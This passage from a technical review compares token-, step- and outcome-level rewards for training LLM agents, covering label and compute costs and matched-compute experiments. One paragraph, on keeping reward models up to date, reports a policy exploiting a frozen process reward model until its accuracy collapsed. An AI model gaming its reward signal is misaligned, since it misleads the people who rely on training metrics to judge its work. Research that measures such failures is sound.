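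A turn's log-ratio combines the log-ratios of its tokens, so the same model can provide rewards for either turns or tokens. Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on WebShop, an online shopping task, and VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The table shows success rates.

| Reward | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Outcome and token rewards | 82.0% | 89.1% |
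| Outcome and step rewards, added before computing advantages | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| Outcome and step rewards, with separate advantages (iStar) | 89.1% | 93.0% |

Token rewards helped, but less than step rewards. Liu and colleagues explain that token rewards are too noisy over long tasks. Suppose a useful turn has 100 tokens, each with a true reward of 0.02 and independent noise of 0.2. Averaging over the turn reduces the noise from ten times the true reward to the same size as it. The way the trainer combines rewards can matter just as much. In the third row, adding the same step rewards to the outcome too early removed most of the benefit.

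Each result in the table comes from a single run. Over three runs, iStar averaged 86.5% on WebShop, while PRIME, which uses token-level rewards, averaged 81.5%. The two methods also train their reward models with different losses. Liu and colleagues report further gains of 14% and 48% on hard social conversations, but these are increases of 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale.

A turn may still be too large a unit to reward. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) criticises step-level methods such as iStar for not distinguishing an agent's reasoning tokens from its action tokens. If an agent reasons well but then clicks the wrong button, a single reward for the turn penalises the reasoning as well as the click.

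### When a finer unit adds signal or noise

The best unit can change from one decision to the next. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for an agent's whole attempt with credit for each step. To estimate the step credit, it compares what happened after the agent saw the same observation in different attempts. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the best weight on the step credit is

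$$\lambda^* = \frac{\eta^2 C + v_E}{\eta^2 C + v_E + v_S}.$$

Here $C$ measures how much the expected result varies between the possible actions, scaled to average 1. The number $\eta$ is the share of this variation that whole-attempt credit misses. The noise in the whole-attempt estimate is $v_E$, and the noise in the step estimate is $v_S$.

Suppose $\eta$ is 1, $v_E$ is 0.5 and $v_S$ is 1.5. The two kinds of credit should then have equal weight for an average decision. Step credit should get a weight of 0.29 when the choice of action hardly matters ($C = 0.1$) and 0.75 when the decision is critical ($C = 4$). Finer credit is therefore worth its extra noise mainly when the choice makes a large difference.

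$C$ can't be observed, so the method, GACA, instead uses how surprising the agent's response was, measured by the average log-probability of its tokens. It gives step credit more weight when the response is more surprising. The table shows success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on household tasks in a text simulation.

| Credit | Success |
|---|---|
| Whole attempt only | 85.94% |
| Step only | 84.60% |
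| Equal mixture | 93.05% |
| Weights from surprise (GACA) | 96.88% |
| The same weights, shuffled within each attempt | 88.54% |

Step credit alone was no better than whole-attempt credit, but the two complemented each other. Shuffling the weights lowered performance by eight points, so it matters which decisions get the finer credit. Each figure comes from the checkpoint that performed best on the evaluation tasks, so all of them are somewhat inflated. The differences may also partly reflect variation between training runs.

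The formula also helps explain why Guo and colleagues could ignore high-probability tokens. When a policy is almost certain to write a token, its likely choices vary little, and a separate reward for that token adds mostly noise. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) likewise treats tokens as too fine a unit when rewards are sparse, and has the policy mark out complete thoughts as it writes.

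Token-level credit has a clearer advantage when an answer has several rewards that depend on different tokens. Zhai and colleagues developed MRTPO for this case and compared it with uniform credit on two tasks. In one, the model wrote database queries, which have three rewards. In the other, it trained on prompts with five to thirteen rewards and was tested on unfamiliar instructions. MRTPO beat uniform credit by more on the unfamiliar instructions. Zhai and colleagues attribute the larger gains to the number of rewards, because uniform credit gives each token more irrelevant rewards as the number grows. The tasks and models also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of rewards.

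## What finer rewards cost in labels and computation

Papers that compare reward models usually give every method the same number of prompts or training steps, without counting the extra resources a finer reward needs at each step, such as human labels, another large model in memory or many more sampled answers. Counting these resources can reverse the ranking of the methods.

### What the labels buy

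The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) describes feedback on whole answers as cheap but poor at locating errors. Human annotation is the gold standard, but it is expensive at scale, and disagreement between annotators limits its reliability. The survey also measured what each kind of annotation adds in HelpSteer3, a dataset of human feedback, and found that simple preferences contained most of the information needed to recover the annotators' overall preference, while scores and written comments added little. Finer labels are more useful for specific aims, such as finding the step where an argument goes wrong.

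ProcessBench tests that ability. The table compares models with seven or eight billion parameters.

| Source of labels | Amount | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| People mark each step (PRM800K) | About 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions | 56.5 |
| Completions sampled from each step (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 solutions, eight completions per step | Poor beyond MATH-level problems |
| A judge model and completions agree (Qwen team) | About 40% of 860,000 samples | 73.5 |
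| A check of the final answer (implicit PRM and TCRM) | One label per answer | 43.2 and 44.9 |

The second row groups the step-level models of 2024, most of which learned from completions. The answer-check models also started from a different base model than the Qwen models in the first and third rows, so some of that gap may come from the base model rather than the labels.

Human step labels take a lot of time. Wu and colleagues' annotators needed about six minutes to mark the errors in one short answer. At that rate, PRM800K's solutions would take 7,500 hours, and competition maths is probably slower to check. Labels from completions take computation instead. If Math-Shepherd's solutions average six steps, eight completions per step come to about 21 million completions. With eight completions per position, OmegaPRM's binary search needs 32 completions for an answer in 16 pieces, instead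 of 128. The judge-based labels seem to give the best return for the effort, since they beat the human ones by 17 points without anyone marking steps by hand. Answer checks take even less work, and a trainer that already runs them gets those labels with no extra work.

### Running costs

Labelling happens once, but a reward model uses memory and computation throughout training. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, note that PPO usually keeps four language models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model. The critic doubles the training computation because it is trained alongside the policy. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, put the memory for a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimiser at 112 gigabytes, or 16 bytes per parameter. A frozen reward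 model of that size needs about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

Some methods need neither a critic nor a reward model. VinePPO estimates the value of each partial answer by sampling continuations from it during training, then discards the continuations. SPO-tree (Guo and colleagues) and *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) arrange the samples in a tree and also train on them.

| Method | Labels | Continuations per step | Extra models | Scoring one answer | Refreshing |
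|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with an answer check | Known answers | 0 | None | One run of a program | Not needed |
| Preference model with PPO | Pairs of answers | 0 | Reward model and critic | One pass by each | Critic at every update; reward model usually frozen |
| Step-level model, human labels | About 800,000 steps | 0 | Step-level model | One pass | Needs new human labels |
| Step-level model, labels from completions | Known answers | 8, before training only | Step-level model | One pass | Needs new completions |
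| Generative step-level model | About 8,000 steps | 0 | Step-level model | A written critique | Needs new step labels |
| Log-ratios, as in PRIME | Known answers | 0 | Reward model and its reference | One pass by each | During training, from checked answers |
| Q-RM with PPO | 45,364 pairs for GSM8K | 0 | Reward model and critic | One pass by each | Critic during training; Q-RM frozen |
| TCRM with PPO | Pairs of answers | 0 | One model in both roles | One pass | Frozen |
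| VinePPO | Known answers | 9, throughout training | None | Checks of the continuations | Not needed |
| TreeRL | Known answers | 2 per branch point | None | Checks of the finished branches | Not needed |

Most of these methods can also keep a reference model for the drift penalty. Besta and colleagues warn that step-level scoring may take several passes per answer. This applies to models that write critiques or run a search, since a direct scorer produces all its step scores in one pass.

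### Keeping a reward model up to date

A frozen reward model needs no updates, but the policy can learn to exploit it. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a frozen Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to reward the steps of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Accuracy on MATH problems ended at 4.3%, compared with 40.8% for ordinary GRPO, and the policy stopped putting its final answers in the required box. Adding the answer check to the reward didn't help. When they used the same model only as a baseline for the checked result, the policy did as well as with GRPO. These were pilots with three runs each, but they fit Nikulkov's finding that a frozen TCRM works about as well as a trained critic when used as a baseline. How often a reward model needs updating therefore depends on whether its scores are used as rewards or only as a baseline.

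The work needed to refresh a reward model depends mostly on its labels. A model that learns from checked answers can reuse the policy's own rollouts, whereas one that learns from preferences or human step labels needs people to judge new answers. Refreshing can also take a lot of computation. In Singh and colleagues' GRPO runs, about 60% of training time was spent updating the policy, so training a reward model of the same size on every rollout might lengthen the run by a similar proportion. Refreshing the model only early in training, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues did, limits the extra computation.

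### Dense rewards at matched compute

Singh and colleagues carried out 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 1,468 GPU-hours. They tested dense rewards on the four Qwen models. Before each study, they recorded its hypotheses and main comparisons in their own repository, not in a public registry. They gave every method the same budget of generated tokens, including continuations and discarded samples, and also compared methods at equal GPU time.

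To compute their main dense reward, they cut each answer at five fixed positions and sample $k$ continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the value of the text before the cut. Each of the six segments gets the change in value from its start to its end, added to GRPO's usual advantage. With $k = 4$, if all four continuations from one cut succeed but only one from the next does, the segment between them gets −0.75.

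Most of the computation goes into generating continuations. Cutting an answer at five points and generating four continuations from each gives 20 continuations, which average about half an answer in length, so scoring one answer takes roughly as many tokens as writing ten. In the first study, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, continuations used 91% of all tokens. There, 12.25 million tokens were enough for 584 updates with ordinary GRPO but only 50 with the dense reward.

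The dense reward led by 1.5 percentage points on MATH problems after the same number of updates, but trailed by 14.3 points after the same number of tokens. The next table shows differences from ordinary GRPO, in percentage points, for a repeat with 12 new pairs of runs, and 24 pairs for the two learned critics. Equal training time here means the time the faster of the two methods needed to use up its tokens.

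| Dense reward | Tokens spent on continuations | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | 91% | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | 83% | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | 70% | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, change in predicted value | 0% | – | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, used as a baseline | 0% | – | +0.7 | −0.7 |

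The deficit is smaller when the methods run for equal time, because the trainer generates and checks the continuations in large, efficient batches but doesn't train on them. Using the same number of tokens took 0.14 hours with four continuations per cut and 0.43 hours with ordinary GRPO.

With four continuations, the dense reward also trailed at an equal token budget on three Qwen3 models, by 8 to 10 points, and on GSM8K, by 9.8 points. The original setting somewhat exaggerated the deficit because it limited answers to 380 tokens. This cut off 73% of the initial policy's answers, so much of the training taught the policy to finish within the limit. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit was 6.6 points.

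The equal-time comparisons in the table stop when the dense reward has used up its tokens. In another study, with 768-token answers, Singh and colleagues let every method train for as long as GRPO needed to use its own token budget, about 1.3 hours. Four continuations per cut then trailed GRPO by 3.3 points. One continuation trailed by 1.1 points, but the margin of error ran from −2.8 to +0.5, so it is unclear which is better. The one-continuation reward needed 25% more time to match GRPO's earlier accuracy.

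The learned critics don't use continuations. A simple regression predicts each prefix's chance of success from the policy's internal representations, and the trainer refits it after every batch. With this critic as a baseline, the policy scored 0.7 points higher than with GRPO at equal tokens, but only at the final evaluation. Fitting the critic added 23–24% to training time, and at equal time the policy scored 0.7 points lower than with GRPO.

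### Why a promising gradient can mislead

Researchers can vet a reward cheaply by checking whether its updates point towards higher accuracy. For an update $u$ and a separate estimate $\hat h$ of the gradient of expected accuracy, Singh and colleagues define efficiency as

$$e = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}\langle u,\hat h\rangle\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2}.$$

The numerator grows when updates point in a useful direction, and the denominator grows when they are noisy. The formula comes from the expected gain of a single gradient step of size $\eta$, which is at least

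$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\langle u,\hat h\rangle - \tfrac{L}{2}\,\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. Choosing the best $\eta$ makes this $e/(2L)$.

With four continuations per cut, the dense reward was 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO per update but only 0.145 times as efficient per token, because each update uses about 11 times as many tokens. Extra continuations add little because sampling noise makes up only 4% of the update's mean squared size. In a second measurement, going from one continuation per cut to four raised efficiency relative to GRPO from 1.55 to 1.63 per update but lowered it from 0.45 to 0.15 per token.

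The measure ranked the three versions of the dense reward correctly but overestimated all three. To turn efficiency into a forecast, Singh and colleagues assumed that GRPO would need only 45% as many tokens to reach the same accuracy as a reward with a per-token efficiency of 0.45. They predicted 35.9% accuracy for one continuation per cut, but the policy reached 34.3%. For the two critics, they predicted average leads over GRPO of 2.0 and 0.9 points during training, but the actual leads were 0.2 and 0.0. Across all five rewards, the forecasts were too high by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average, which is as large as the gains in question. The measure describes one step of ideal size from the initial policy, whereas real training takes hundreds of steps at a fixed learning rate, with an optimiser that rescales each update, while the policy keeps changing.

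Giving the dense reward too much weight can also reduce accuracy, even when the update points in a good direction. In a separate set of runs with a higher learning rate, Singh and colleagues gave the dense reward five times the weight of the outcome advantage, and accuracy in one run fell from 25% to 12%. Throughout that drop, the part of the update that GRPO could not have produced by reweighting whole answers stayed almost perfectly aligned with the reference gradient. With small weights, the dense reward came within three points of GRPO's accuracy after the same number of updates.

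Other uses of the computation did better. Singh and colleagues trained on prompts that the policy was predicted to solve about half the time, and with the same number of tokens gained 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They saw no clear gain on the other four models with the same set of problems. Even the two gains were hard to distinguish from the effect of better tuning, because doubling GRPO's initial learning rate, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B also letting it decay, came within half a point of them.

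### VinePPO's faster training

Kazemnejad and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about continuations. VinePPO samples nine continuations from every reasoning step and uses the change in success rate, instead of PPO's critic, to assign credit to that step's tokens. Each iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long with a 7-billion-parameter one. But VinePPO needed only a ninth as many updates to reach PPO's best accuracy with the small model, and about a third as many with the larger one. Overall, it reached that accuracy 3.0 times faster with the small model and 1.5 times faster with the larger one.

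The comparison isolates credit assignment well because VinePPO kept all of PPO's settings and changed only the value estimates. For most of training, PPO's critic picked the best of five possible next steps at close to chance, even though standard measures of its fit looked good. VinePPO reached higher accuracy in less time with nine continuations than with one or three. More continuations may have helped because VinePPO relies on the resulting estimates for all its credit, while Singh and colleagues added theirs to an advantage that GRPO had already computed.

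The two papers' main results conflict less than they seem to, because VinePPO's speed-up is over PPO, and GRPO takes less compute than PPO because it has no critic to train. VinePPO was also more accurate than GRPO when both used the same number of training answers, but that comparison doesn't count VinePPO's continuations. In their longer study, Singh and colleagues tested a variant modelled on VinePPO, and it scored 1.1 points below GRPO at equal time.

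### Training on the continuations

Sampling attempts as a tree lets a trainer get more of them from the same number of tokens. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start with a few complete attempts and branch off from random points in them. On average, a branch uses about half as many tokens as a complete attempt. Two attempts with two branches each therefore use about as many tokens as four separate attempts but yield six.

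TreeRL branches at the two tokens where the policy was least certain in each of six answers, with two new continuations from each. This gives 30 answers for roughly the tokens of 16 separate ones. The value $V$ of a step is the share of finished answers below it that are correct, and the step's credit is

$$\frac{\big(V - V_{\text{root}}\big) + \big(V - V_{\text{parent}}\big)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $V_{\text{root}}$ is the success rate of all 30 answers, $V_{\text{parent}}$ is the value of the step before, and $n$ is the number of finished answers that contain the step. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ keeps shared openings, which appear in many training answers, from counting too much.

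A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 44.5% on six maths and coding benchmarks with TreeRL and 41.6% with separate answers. When Hou and colleagues trained on just 16 of the 30 answers, using the same credit formula, the average fell by 3.2 points, to slightly below the result for separate answers. The benefit therefore seems to depend on having more answers to train on. The extra answers also require more computation, because each update covers 480 answers instead of 256, and sampling from the tree took about twice as long.

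When Singh and colleagues trained on two continuations per cut as well as on the original answers, updates also slowed, from 6 to 45 seconds per iteration. At equal time, this variant trailed GRPO by 5.2 points, more than any other variant in the study.

Guo and colleagues provide the most direct counterevidence. Their methods beat GRPO at equal wall-clock time on GSM8K and harder problems with a limit of about 2,000 tokens. SPO-tree samples 216 answers to each question but trains only on segments that did better or worse than their alternatives. It also spreads the answers over eight iterations so that the policy doesn't overfit to one question. Their methods update only low-probability tokens, which adds almost no computation. Applying just this restriction to GRPO produced most of the improvement on GSM8K, so it may explain more of the lead at equal time than the continuations do.

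### How the recipes differ

Singh and colleagues describe their versions as adaptations of the published methods, not reproductions.

| Method | Branch points | Samples at each | Trains on them | Longest training answer | Policy size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinePPO-style variant (Singh and colleagues) | Five fixed positions | 4 | No | 768 tokens | 1.5B |
| Continuation reuse (Singh and colleagues) | Five fixed positions | 2 | Yes | 768 tokens | 1.5B |
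| VinePPO | Every reasoning step | 9 | No | 1,024 tokens | 1.1B and 7B |
| SPO-tree (Guo and colleagues) | The prompt, then after 30 and 60 tokens | 6 | Yes | About 4,000 tokens | 1.1B and 1.5B |
| TreeRL | The two least certain tokens in each of six answers | 2 | Yes | 8,192 tokens | 7B to 14B |

VinePPO also starts from models fine-tuned on the task and collects 512 answers per iteration, while the adapted version collects 64. Fixed positions can fall in the middle of a calculation, which may make the credit less useful than credit for complete steps. The matched-compute result is strong evidence about one family of rewards on small models, but weaker evidence about the methods in the last three rows.

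### Longer answers and agents

The computation needed to score every step grows faster than the length of the answer, so figures for 768 tokens can't safely be extrapolated to the tens of thousands that reasoning models write. If steps stay the same length, an answer ten times as long has ten times as many steps, and each continuation is also about ten times as long. Scoring every step then takes about a hundred times as many tokens, compared with ten times as many for writing the answer. Using a fixed number of cuts avoids the extra growth but makes each segment longer and its credit coarser.

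Generation also takes a larger share of the time in larger systems. Besta and colleagues describe it as the bottleneck, whereas updates took longer than generation for GRPO in the matched-compute study. Continuations could therefore take relatively more time at scale. But a single reward gives less information about each part of a long answer, so finer credit may be more useful for long answers.

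The matched-compute study includes no long agent tasks, which could benefit most. Ji and colleagues applied their tree method to agents that answer questions with a search engine, treating each turn as one step. With a 3-billion-parameter model, they report that the method outperformed separate attempts given four times the budget. Their budget counts tokens and tool calls but not the time spent training on the extra attempts. Search also suits branching because queries, unlike many agent actions, don't change anything that the trainer would have to restore at each branch point.
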